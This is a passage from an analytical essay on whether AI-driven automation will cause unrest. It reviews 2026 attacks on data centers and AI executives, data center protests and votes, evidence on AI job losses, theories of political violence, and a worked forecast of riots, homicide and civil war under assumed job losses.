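The police called the shooting isolated and targeted, and the FBI joined the investigation (Mirror Indy, 2026). A neighborhood group formed to fight the data center condemned the violence. Gibson still supported the project after the shooting, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Axios also reported that the widespread opposition to data centers in the area had never turned violent before. In May, ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) still described the attacker as unidentified, and there seems to have been no arrest since. Opponents are now trying to vote out Gibson and other councilors (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors*, 2026).

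Four days after the shooting, a man threw a Molotov cocktail over a fence at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, a few hours later at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses and told guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside.

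Moreno-Gama faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and is now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*, 2026). No court had tested the allegations by July, when a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

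Two days after the fire, police arrested two more people over a shot allegedly fired toward Altman's house. Police suspected them of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly, so the incident may have had nothing to do with AI.

### Sabotage in Arizona and Europe

On 21 June 2026 there was an explosion and fire at an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data center. A grand jury has indicted a 23-year-old man on five felony charges (Rossmann 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*). He allegedly tried to attach a homemade bomb to a circuit breaker (Corrado 2026, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). Neither report gives a motive, and substations also supply homes and shops, so it is too early to count this as an attack on AI.

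In Europe, small anarchist groups have done most of the damage. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano 2026) lists their recent attacks. In November 2025, a cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data center at Meudon, near Paris. In January 2026, a network called the Vulkangruppe attacked power cables in Berlin, cutting off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. In April, cells used incendiary devices to attack the construction site of a technology center in Pisa and electrical facilities in central France that supply arms factories.

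| Attack | Date | Apparent motive | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arson at an AI data center site, Meudon | November 2025 | AI's use in surveillance and war | Anarchist cell |
| Power cables, Berlin | January 2026 | Fossil fuels and AI's use of electricity | Vulkangruppe |
| Shots at Ron Gibson's home, Indianapolis | 6 April 2026 | Opposition to a local data center | Unidentified |
| Incendiary devices, Pisa | 7 April 2026 | Links between research and war | Anarchist cell |
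| Firebomb at Sam Altman's home, San Francisco | 10 April 2026 | Fear of human extinction | A 20-year-old man, charged |
| Explosion at a substation, Mesa | 21 June 2026 | Unknown | A 23-year-old man, charged |

The three American attacks killed nobody. There is no comprehensive database of violence against technology, so nobody knows whether such attacks are becoming more common. Lubrano says researchers have often classified these incidents as left-wing, anarchist or right-wing violence, and wants them to reclassify the cases.

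Some of the European sabotage would probably have happened without the AI boom. The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, or nearly one a year, and most of that period came before ChatGPT's release. Its targets have included railways and a Tesla factory. A network that already attacks power lines can cite AI as another reason without attacking more often.

### What the attackers wanted

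The Altman case is the best evidence for fear of extinction as a motive. Moreno-Gama had allegedly written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, illness may explain the firebombing better than this belief does, since many people share the belief and almost none of them commit such attacks. In Indianapolis, the apparent motive was local opposition to data centers. The anarchist groups wrote about war, surveillance and the environment.

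None of the attackers is known to have been a displaced worker, but nobody has identified Gibson's attacker and most members of the anarchist cells are anonymous. The closest case is that of a warehouse worker in Ontario, California, who still had his job when he allegedly set fire to his distribution center in April 2026, causing about $500 million in damage. Prosecutors say he filmed himself complaining about his pay, and he did not mention AI.

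The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* concludes that the Indianapolis and San Francisco attacks are not enough on their own to show that a unified movement exists. The targets had little in common, and the two attacks seem to have had different motives. Lubrano agrees there was no coordinated campaign but thinks separate attackers are converging on similar targets. He expects more sabotage and warns that the attack on Altman could inspire copycats.

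### Demonstrations, arrests and strikes

Protest has been far more common than violence. ACLED recorded close to 75 American demonstrations against data centers in the first four months of 2026, more than 40 percent of them (at least 30) in April. The April protests made up about 4 percent of the country's 789 demonstrations that month. There were roughly as many protests against President Trump that month, though anti-Trump protest had been much larger at other times.

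Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers Is Astounding*, counted at least 37 arrests connected with data center protests by early August. In another 12 cases, police stopped protesters or speakers from confronting officials, and the real number is probably higher because such incidents seldom make the news. Those arrested included farmers and physics teachers. In Hobart, Indiana, police arrested a maintenance manager at a public meeting about an Amazon data center after he refused to identify himself before speaking. According to Wilkins, the protesters shared a belief that elected officials were putting technology companies ahead of voters.

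*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials as opposition to data centers spread. Threats are hard to count, and officials may report more of them after an attack like the one on Gibson's home.

Strikes over AI have so far been peaceful. About 11,500 film and television writers in the United States stopped work for 148 days in 2023, and actors joined them for 118 days. Pay was at least as important as AI in both disputes, but the unions also won limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts or copy an actor's face and voice. Video game performers struck from July 2024 until the following summer, mainly over AI copies of their work. These workers had strong unions that bargained with a small number of employers, much like the American dockers who negotiated over containers.

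Workers without a union may resist more quietly. *What history can teach us about AI backlash* (Wyler, 2026) cites a report that nearly 30 percent of knowledge workers in the United States, Britain and Europe, and 44 percent of the youngest generation, are sabotaging their employer's AI plans. A figure that high probably includes many people who only refuse to use the software, which is much less serious than breaking a machine.

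### Votes against data centers

Voters have used their many chances to try to stop data centers. After the council in Festus, Missouri, a town of 12,000, approved a data center, voters removed all four council members who were up for re-election. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide halt to data center construction, but the governor vetoed it. Candidates in at least 21 races across 18 states mentioned data centers in television advertisements before the midterm elections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Data Center Backlash Scrambles US Midterm Politics* (2026).

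In November 2026, voters sided against the industry on nearly all of 41 ballot measures about data centers. Such measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the results don't show that data centers would lose everywhere.

Opponents of data centers have complained mainly about electricity bills, noise, water and land use, not jobs. Votes on data centers are therefore weak evidence of how people will respond if AI takes their work, but they show that a group with a local grievance can often get what it wants without violence. Someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction, or a graduate who can't find a first job, has no comparable measure to vote for.

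### How many jobs has AI taken?

The best evidence, which mostly covers the years to 2025, shows small job losses overall and larger ones among young workers in some occupations. American unemployment rose from 3.6 percent in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 4.4 percent in December 2025. Higher interest rates alone could explain a rise of that size. In October 2025, researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of occupations in the American workforce was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

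In Denmark, which has better records, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect, such as accounting and software development, and matched their answers to official data on pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect larger than about 1 percent on earnings or hours.

An average can hide losses among people just starting work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of Americans. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed workers. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall. Because the 13 percent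 is a relative figure, it combines losses in the exposed jobs with growth elsewhere.

Young programmers had also benefited from a hiring boom in 2021 and 2022 that was bound to end. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors removed part of this problem by controlling for changes that affected a whole firm, but they did not control for a firm deciding it had hired too many programmers in particular. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers, though they found tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into those jobs. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but this finding is close to the others.

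Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied the résumés of workers at 285,000 American firms and found that firms using generative AI cut junior jobs mainly by hiring fewer people rather than by dismissing staff. This is attrition, as on many American farms, and it harms young people who would otherwise have been hired.

Employers do dismiss some people and blame AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 for which employers gave AI as the reason, out of 1.2 million. With about 159 million people in payroll jobs, the share is

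55,000 / 159,000,000 ≈ 0.03 percent

of workers in a year. Threshing machines took about 0.5 percent a year in England before the Swing riots. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others replace people without announcing it. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be below the English rate. AI systems improved a great deal in 2026, however, and losses in that year may have been larger.

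### Anger without anyone to blame

If few people have lost work to AI, lost work can't be the main explanation for the attacks. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, offers a broader explanation based on what he calls the accountability gap, in which AI spreads a decision across so many people that nobody seems to have made it. For example, software may refuse a person's claim for benefits because of choices that engineers made months earlier without knowing anything about that person.

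He then draws on earlier research into political violence, which suggests that people are more likely to act on a grievance if they can name someone responsible. He argues that when the chain of responsibility is too long to follow, people choose a visible substitute, such as a chief executive, a researcher, a councilor who approved a data center, or the data center itself. If executives hire more guards, attackers may turn to people with less protection. He adds that AI spreads faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can adapt, so more people come to believe they have no legitimate way to get help.

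People have attacked similar targets before. In 2020, during a wave of false claims that 5G phone networks spread COVID-19, attackers destroyed about 90 phone masts in Britain. Lubrano also accepts the argument and thinks the gap makes further attacks more likely.

The two April attacks don't fit it particularly well. Gibson had publicly supported the project that the note opposed, so he was not a substitute for an unknown decision-maker. Altman runs one of the companies that Moreno-Gama allegedly wanted to stop, and the harm in question was a future catastrophe rather than a decision that had already hurt Moreno-Gama. The Luddites, too, usually knew whose frames they were breaking. People attack visible targets even when they know who is responsible, so an attack on a data center would not by itself show that the gap was the cause.

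Veilleux-Lepage presents his argument as a framework and doesn't test it. He acknowledges the most serious objection, that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances and fewer than a handful have allegedly acted on them. He answers that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory a poor guide to how many attacks to expect. If 100 million people were angry about AI and three of them attacked someone, only about one angry person in 33 million would be an attacker.

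### What a mass revolt would need

Joachim Voth, who worked on the studies of threshing machines and European budget cuts, is more skeptical about collective violence. As Wyler recounts, he told the Swiss newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* in May 2026 that a revolt would need large-scale job losses at the same time and place among people with strong common interests. The farm laborers of 1830 met these conditions, since they lived in neighboring parishes and had the same skills and employers. Voth doubts that an insurance office worker has much in common with a programmer who can retrain. He said that large-scale losses had not occurred, "and perhaps they never will".

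Voth's argument fits the strikes well. Hollywood's writers shared an employer group, a union and, for the most part, a city, and they organized over AI before it had taken many of their jobs. Lawyers, illustrators and customer service workers share none of these. But people who live near planned data centers also share an interest in one place, and they have organized without losing any work. A revolt over jobs may need the conditions Voth describes, but people also have other reasons to organize over AI.

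Voth's conditions also mostly don't apply to lone attackers, who don't need anyone to join them. So he and Veilleux-Lepage are mostly explaining different things, and both could be right. There could be occasional attacks on executives and officials for years without anything like the Swing riots. Voth's case would be weaker if one occupation quickly lost its work in towns that depended on it, such as those with several large call centers.

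### Automation and voting

Workers who are too scattered to revolt can still vote. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, examines how industrial robots affected elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. The study could not rely on voters' current jobs to measure their exposure to robots, because someone replaced by a robot might already have a different job.

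Instead, they predicted each person's likely occupation from age, sex, education and the jobs that had existed in the region beforehand. They weighted each occupation by how easily machines could do it, then multiplied the result by the pace at which the country was installing robots. Suppose a man with a given background has a 40 percent chance of being a machine operator, a job with an automation score of 0.9, and a 60 percent chance of being a teacher, with a score of 0.1. His vulnerability is

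0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

A woman with a 10 percent chance of being an operator and a 90 percent chance of being a teacher would have a vulnerability of 0.18. People with higher exposure were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. To reduce the risk that some other factor in a country was driving both its robot use and its politics, Anelli and his coauthors also predicted each country's robot use from that of other countries, and the result held.

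*We Were the Robots*, an earlier version of this work, suggests why. People more exposed to automation were gloomier about their finances, less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. These feelings could also make people less willing to accept an election result, but the study measured votes and attitudes, not violence.

Robots mostly replaced factory workers, whereas many of the people exposed to AI are young graduates in office jobs, who tend to vote differently from factory workers. AI could therefore change how people vote without shifting votes to the right.

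## Can this record be used to forecast stability under transformative AI?

The studies of robots and voting, like the rest of this record, describe past changes. Transformative AI may be a larger change than any of them, and a forecast that applies this record to it depends heavily on choices the forecaster makes before calculating anything.

### Setting up a forecast

The forecaster first specifies the country, period and outcome, such as whether a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths will begin in Canada before 2037. A forecast that AI will cause unrest is too vague to score. The forecaster then chooses a reference class, finds its base rate, and adjusts that rate for the size of the shock, compensation, pace and institutions. Finally, the forecaster widens the range to allow for errors in all of these.

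Suppose a rich democracy has 50 million people, working courts and ordinary unemployment benefits. Over ten years, AI takes the work of 10 percent of its workers, and half of them find other jobs. If 60 percent of adults had jobs at the start, 57 percent would have them at the end. Losing 1 percent of jobs a year would be faster than the loss of threshing work in England but slower than China's layoffs.

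The European data that Ponticelli and Voth used show 0.68 incidents of unrest per country-year from 1994 on. About a third of incidents over the whole period were riots, which suggests 2.3 riots per country in ten years, counting only those large enough to reach a foreign newspaper. English parishes with a threshing machine were about twice as likely to riot as the others, so I assume that AI doubles the national rate. This is probably too high, because most parishes had no machine.

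**Homicide.** The assumed baseline is one killing a year per 100,000 people, roughly the western European level, or 500 a year in a country of 50 million. The Brazilian estimates imply that a fall in employment from 60 to 57 percent would raise homicide by about 30 percent. But in Mexican towns without drug traffickers, killings did not increase after factory jobs disappeared, and organized crime is weaker in most rich democracies than in Brazil. This estimate therefore uses a third of the Brazilian effect, or 10 percent, and assumes that unemployment benefits halve it to 5 percent, or 25 more killings a year.

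In Fearon and Laitin's data, Western countries had about 0.2 civil war onsets per 100 country-years, or a 2 percent chance per country over ten years. In Ciccone's data on poorer countries, a large change in farm prices moved the yearly risk by about 30 percent. I assume that AI, as a bigger shock, would raise the yearly risk by half.

| Step | Riots | Homicide | Civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 2.3 in ten years | 500 a year | 2 percent in ten years |
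| Size of the shock | Assumed to double the rate | Assumed to add 10 percent | Assumed to raise the yearly risk by half |
| Compensation | No change, if the government avoids large cuts | Assumed to halve the increase | No change, for lack of evidence |
| Pace | No change | No change | No change |
| Institutions | Already in the starting rate | Already in the starting rate | Already in the starting rate |
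| Forecast | 4.6 in ten years | 525 a year | 3 percent in ten years |
| Range | 2 to 11 | 500 to 650 a year | 0.2 to 9 percent |

The ranges are not adjusted for the pace of change because the comparison of twelve episodes could not separate its effect from that of the size of the change. The low ends assume that AI has no effect. The high end for riots uses twice the rate for 1919 to 2008 instead of twice the recent rate, and the high end for homicide assumes the full effect found in Brazil. The range for civil war is wide because it is based on only two wars. The true yearly rate could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.66 per 100.

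Even a correct forecast of riots would be hard to confirm, because one country's experience would be weak evidence either way. If AI had no effect, this country would still have more riots than in the previous decade about 40 percent of the time, by chance alone. If AI doubled the rate, that would happen about 75 percent of the time.

The homicide forecast is for 25 more killings a year, or 250 over the decade if the rise begins at once. The civil war forecast is for a one-percentage-point increase in risk. A war would have to kill 25,000 people on average for that increase to cause as many expected deaths (0.01 × 25,000 = 250). Under these assumptions, ordinary murder accounts for more of the expected harm than one would guess from most discussions of unrest, which leave it out.

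### The same country in a different reference class

Rich democracies resemble the hypothetical country in their institutions, but few have lost a tenth of their jobs in a decade. The post-communist states went through shocks of that size. Eight of the 27 had a war in the 1990s, so a forecaster who used them would start with a 30 percent chance of war, ten times the first estimate. The forecaster would not need to raise this rate to account for the shock, since all 27 countries had one.

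Most of those wars were about borders, which are not in dispute in the example. The five states that kept their old borders, none of which had a civil war, are a closer match. A common rule for samples this small adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives

(0 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 14 percent.

The forecast for civil war is now 3, 14 or 30 percent, depending on the reference class. Giving 90 percent of the weight to rich democracies (3 percent) and 10 percent to the five states (14 percent) produces a forecast of about 4 percent, and weighting them equally produces 8.5 percent. We can't tell from the record which weights are right. East Germany is the closest match on both counts, with huge job losses and generous support, but it is a single case.

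The homicide estimate changes even more. If killings rose as they did in Russia between 1990 and 1994, from 14 to 32 per 100,000 people, the example country would have about 640 more a year instead of 25 more. Russia's police had largely stopped functioning, so the higher figure is closer to a forecast of what would happen if the state also failed.

The riot forecast can't be moved to the new reference class. Polish newspapers reported about 118 violent protests in five years, which would be roughly 310 in ten years for a country of 50 million. Most of the gap between that figure and the forecast of 4.6 exists because the Polish count includes small clashes reported in local newspapers, while the forecast counts large riots reported in a foreign one. A forecaster who changes the reference class has to check that it still counts the same kind of event.

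### Why the adjustments can't simply be multiplied

A country's features overlap, so giving each its own multiplier can count the same advantage twice. If rich countries have a tenth of the average risk of civil war and full democracies have a third, multiplying the two would give a rich democracy a thirtieth. That would be too low, because most of the rich countries behind the first figure were already democracies. The table therefore makes no separate adjustment for institutions.

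The effect of one feature also depends on the others, as in the Mexican towns and in Besley and Persson's comparison of weak and strong institutions. So no single multiplier for "a large shock" applies everywhere, and an average from poor countries probably overstates the effect in rich ones.

Many published multipliers also apply to odds, not probabilities. Fearon and Laitin's figure for new states is 5.25. Multiplying an 18 percent probability by 5.25 gives 94.5 percent, which is wrong. The correct method multiplies the odds, 18 to 82 or about 0.22, by 5.25 to get 1.15, a probability of 54 percent. For very small risks the two methods nearly agree, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

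Errors also compound. If each of four multipliers could be wrong by a factor of two, their product would typically be wrong by a factor of about four if the errors were unrelated, and by a factor of sixteen if they all ran in the same direction. One or two well-supported adjustments are usually better than many weak ones.

### Turchin's forecast for 2020

The best-known forecast of unrest in rich countries is Peter Turchin's. He based it on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone had developed to explain revolutions in early modern states. Goldstone later led the Task Force's paper on forecasting instability. According to the theory, an oversupply of workers lowers wages and enriches employers. More people then become rich or educated enough to expect positions of power, but the number of positions doesn't keep up, which Turchin calls "elite overproduction". Rivals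 for power split into factions, and some of them recruit followers among the poor while the state runs short of money.

Turchin combined these pressures in an index:

political stress = mass mobilization × elite competition × state fiscal distress.

Mass mobilization rises when wages fall relative to output per head, when more people live in cities, and when more of them are in their twenties. Elite competition rises with the number of elites and with the pressure on their incomes. Fiscal distress is government debt relative to GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

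If wages fall by a fifth relative to output, elite competition rises by half, and debt grows from 60 to 90 percent of GDP, with everything else unchanged, the index rises by a factor of 1.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 2.8. That increase can't be converted into a number of riots or a probability of war. Multiplying the three pressures is also an assumption of the theory, not a measured result of how they interact.

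In 2010 the journal *Nature* asked researchers where their fields would be in ten years. Turchin answered that the United States and western Europe probably faced a decade of growing instability. He added that American violence peaked about every 50 years and could do so again around 2020. In 2020 the police killing of George Floyd led to protests and riots, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol.

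Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, scored the forecast before those events, with data up to 2018. They found that demonstrations and riots had become about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, with a similar pattern in Britain and increases in France, Italy and Spain. Turchin deserves some credit, because unrest had been falling for decades and extending that trend would have produced a wrong forecast.

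The test was still easy to pass. The forecast didn't specify how much unrest would confirm it, and unrest was so low in 2010 that a modest number of events could multiply it tenfold. Most of the new events were peaceful. Demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one in the United States after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the 1960s peak. Turchin published the details of the American model only in 2013, and other researchers published the British one in 2017, seven years into the decade it was meant to predict.

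The political writer William Davies is harsher. In *Peter Turchin's empty prophecies* (2023), he argues that Turchin was lucky, since the United States was already becoming unstable after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the theory adds little to what others had written about inequality. A review in the magazine Compact objects that Turchin never settles who counts as elite and pays too little attention to ordinary people. Before 2020, the economist Robin Hanson took a middle position on his blog Overcoming Bias, writing that the 50-year pattern "mildly" raised his expectation of unrest. That seems about right, given that the pattern has only three peaks.

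Unlike most forecasters of unrest, Turchin set thresholds in advance. In *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, he wrote in January 2017 that his theory would be wrong unless, by 2025, the United States had both more than 100 deadly events of political violence in five years and more than 5 deaths per million people in the same period.

Turchin (2026) reports in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* that the latest five-year count just exceeded 100 events. He calls the prediction fulfilled but doesn't mention deaths. With a population of about 340 million, meeting the death threshold required some 1,700 deaths, or about 17 for each of 100 events. That is very unlikely, because he also reports that most of the events were attacks by individuals. The event threshold was also easier to reach than it looked, since a reader of the 2017 post estimated that shooting rampages,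 which Turchin's database includes, were already running at about 70 every five years.

Sources disagree even on assassinations. Hogg (2024), in *One of the few forecasters to predict violence and chaos in 2020*, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that the assassinations and lynchings in Turchin's model had not happened. The Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* counts seven assassinations from 2020 to 2024, using Turchin's own database. That is more than at the peak of the 1960s and half as many as in the late 1860s.

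The historical evidence for the theory also has selection bias. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that fit it, from the English Civil War to the Arab Spring, but nearly all are places and times chosen because a crisis happened. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field, found 35 works centered on the theory. Only two set out to test it, and one of those was Turchin and Korotayev's own. Turchin's team now plans to publish forecasts for twelve more countries, which would be a much better test if they include numbers and dates.

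### Forecasting wars month by month

Conflict researchers score their forecasts more strictly. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. For 2026, PRIO reported, the system projected the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, all of which already had armed conflicts.

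Predicting that a war will continue is much easier than predicting a new one. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier contest in which teams forecast changes in the number of deaths. Most models did worse, by common measures, than a rule that always predicted no change. Even the sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

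Forecasting is hard because deaths from such conflicts are rare. Some 87 percent of country-months in the VIEWS data have none, so a model can score well by predicting zero everywhere. Forecasting only the average can also hide the danger. A 60 percent chance of 2 deaths and a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2, but only the second includes a possible massacre. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked teams to give probabilities for the full range of outcomes. Conflict deaths are less rare when counted over a year. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that 77 countries, or 40 percent, had at least one between August 2024 and July 2025.

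Economic data seem to add little to these short forecasts. The model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) uses only the location and timing of past violence. It outperformed the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used political and economic data, on the main measure for all three types of violence. Both models mostly beat the no-change rule. Past violence may already reflect the effects of poverty and bad government, so this result doesn't show that economic conditions are harmless.

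Such models are little help in forecasting stability over a decade of automation. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) judges that even 12 months probably exceeds the limit of reliable forecasting from recent patterns of violence. Their training data also begin around 1990 and include no rich democracy where machines replaced a large share of workers. Once trouble starts, the models could still help predict whether it will spread in the next few months.

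### How fast do experts expect automation to come?

The worked example assumed that 10 percent of workers lose their jobs in ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14 percent. Rapid progress meant that AI could run a business as well as a very competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks.

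If that happened, the median economist expected the share of American adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. The economists attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or 10 million jobs, to AI. That is about 6 percent of the labor force over 25 years, or 0.24 percent a year, which is slower than the loss of English threshing work. The labor force would shrink faster at first, by about 1.1 percent a year from all causes until 2030, which is close to the rate in the worked example. These figures leave out people who lose a job and find another, so they understate displacement.

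The economists were unsure of these numbers. Their 80 percent range for the share in the labor force in 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61 percent. At the low end, the labor force would shrink by 27 percent, a loss about as large as Hungary's in the 1990s but spread over 25 years instead of seven. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has improved so much since then that they might now think rapid progress more likely.

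Other forecasts are slower or narrower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the year when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Both dates assume it happens this century. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 11 forecasters gave a 6 percent chance that American employment in finance, insurance and professional services would fall by more than 1 percent in any month before 2030. A loss of 0.9 percent every month would not count, so this forecast covers a sudden collapse but not a steady decline.

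Few forecasts address unrest itself. Some of the surveyed economists named social unrest or collapse as an extreme possibility but gave no probability for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Such an event could be an accident or a cyberattack, so these estimates can't be used to predict riots. Turchin expects American violence to stay high through the 2020s, but he bases this on wages and elites, not AI. Experts may also be too pessimistic about politics. Bright Line Watch, a project that surveys political scientists, corrects its experts' forecasts for pessimism in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

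### Nowhere else to go

In the past, displaced workers could often find other kinds of work. Young women became typists instead of telephone operators, and farm families moved to cities with factories. AI could take over work in many occupations at once, including the ones displaced workers would otherwise move into.

Experts disagree about how far AI will transform society, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts their views into three groups. One group expects that whichever country builds superhuman AI first will dominate the others. Another expects humanity to lose control of such AI. The third expects AI to replace human labor without overturning the economic order. Even within this third group, some foresee only partial automation, while others foresee an economy in which people take part only as owners and consumers.

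In the worked example, the change would affect the assumption that half of displaced workers find new jobs. If none did, employment would fall from 60 to 54 percent, and the same Brazilian estimates and discounts would give about 60 additional killings a year instead of 25. The effect on riots is less clear. Retirement can absorb more of the job losses when they are spread across many occupations, but young people would be shut out of all those occupations at once.

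### When strikes lose their force

A strike works by stopping production. If workers produce everything a firm sells, a complete walkout stops all of its output. If AI produces 80 percent, the same walkout stops only 20 percent. American miners and dockers won pay and pensions in return for accepting machines because employers still needed their labor during the change. Workers whose employers no longer need them could not make such a bargain, and they might turn to blockades, sabotage or electoral politics. Small groups that keep AI running, such as electrical engineers, could gain bargaining power even as other workers lose it.

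Some writers on AI risk go further and expect people to gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as institutions stop depending on them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that this leaves out resistance. He argues that people will organize for and against AI, and that its path may branch or reverse as a result. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives. The attacks and data center votes of 2026 are consistent with this, since few of the people involved had lost work to AI. But Jedlička uses historical cases as illustrations and doesn't estimate how likely an upheaval is.

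### Educated losers and watchful states

Weavers, farm laborers and miners bore most of the earlier losses, whereas AI threatens office workers and graduates. In Turchin's theory this group is the most dangerous, because frustrated graduates can become a movement's leaders. Egypt fits the theory well. Before 2011 its universities had expanded much faster than the supply of suitable jobs, and unemployed graduates were prominent in the protests that brought down President Hosni Mubarak.

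The review in Compact accepts the Egyptian case but points out that far more rural religious Muslims also opposed Mubarak. It adds that some famous rebels had good prospects, such as Fidel Castro, a successful lawyer from a rich family. Graduates in rich democracies vote more than other people and often have savings, which gives them alternatives to violence. They may be more likely to vote out the governing party than to fight it, though Turchin argues that a few well-organized people can be enough.

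Governments will have better means of watching their citizens. AI can read messages, recognize faces and follow movements on a scale that would once have needed huge numbers of police. Amadori and colleagues cite the view that such surveillance might make a totalitarian government unshakable. They also note that a country that won a race for advanced AI might not stay stable at home. Compact makes a similar point about the present, faulting Turchin for ignoring how much the American state's powers of control have grown since 1980.

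Surveillance probably works better against organizations than against people acting alone, who send fewer messages that could be intercepted. If so, it could reduce riots and insurgency but leave lone attacks about as common as before. Turchin's finding that individuals now commit most American political violence is consistent with this, although weaker parties and unions could also explain it.

### A larger surplus to share

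AI could also make compensation much easier to afford. In the survey, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year if AI progressed rapidly, compared with 2.5 percent in the ordinary forecast. Annual output in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. The extra $11 trillion is about $1.1 million a year for each of the 10 million jobs lost to AI. By contrast, Poland and Hungary had to pay their early pensioners out of shrinking economies.

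Most of the gain may go to people who need no compensation. The same economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050 if progress was rapid. The share was 66 percent in early 2024, according to Federal Reserve figures that Hogg cites. In Besley and Persson's model, a larger surplus keeps the peace only if institutions make the winners share it.

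Economists and the public also favor different policies. In total, 57 percent of the public and 14 percent of the economists supported a job guarantee, while 48 percent of the public and 37 percent of the economists supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. About 72 percent of the economists supported retraining for workers whose jobs AI threatens, but they gave it only a 10 percent chance of becoming policy. They expected it to add about 2.8 million Americans to the labor force by 2030 if progress was rapid.
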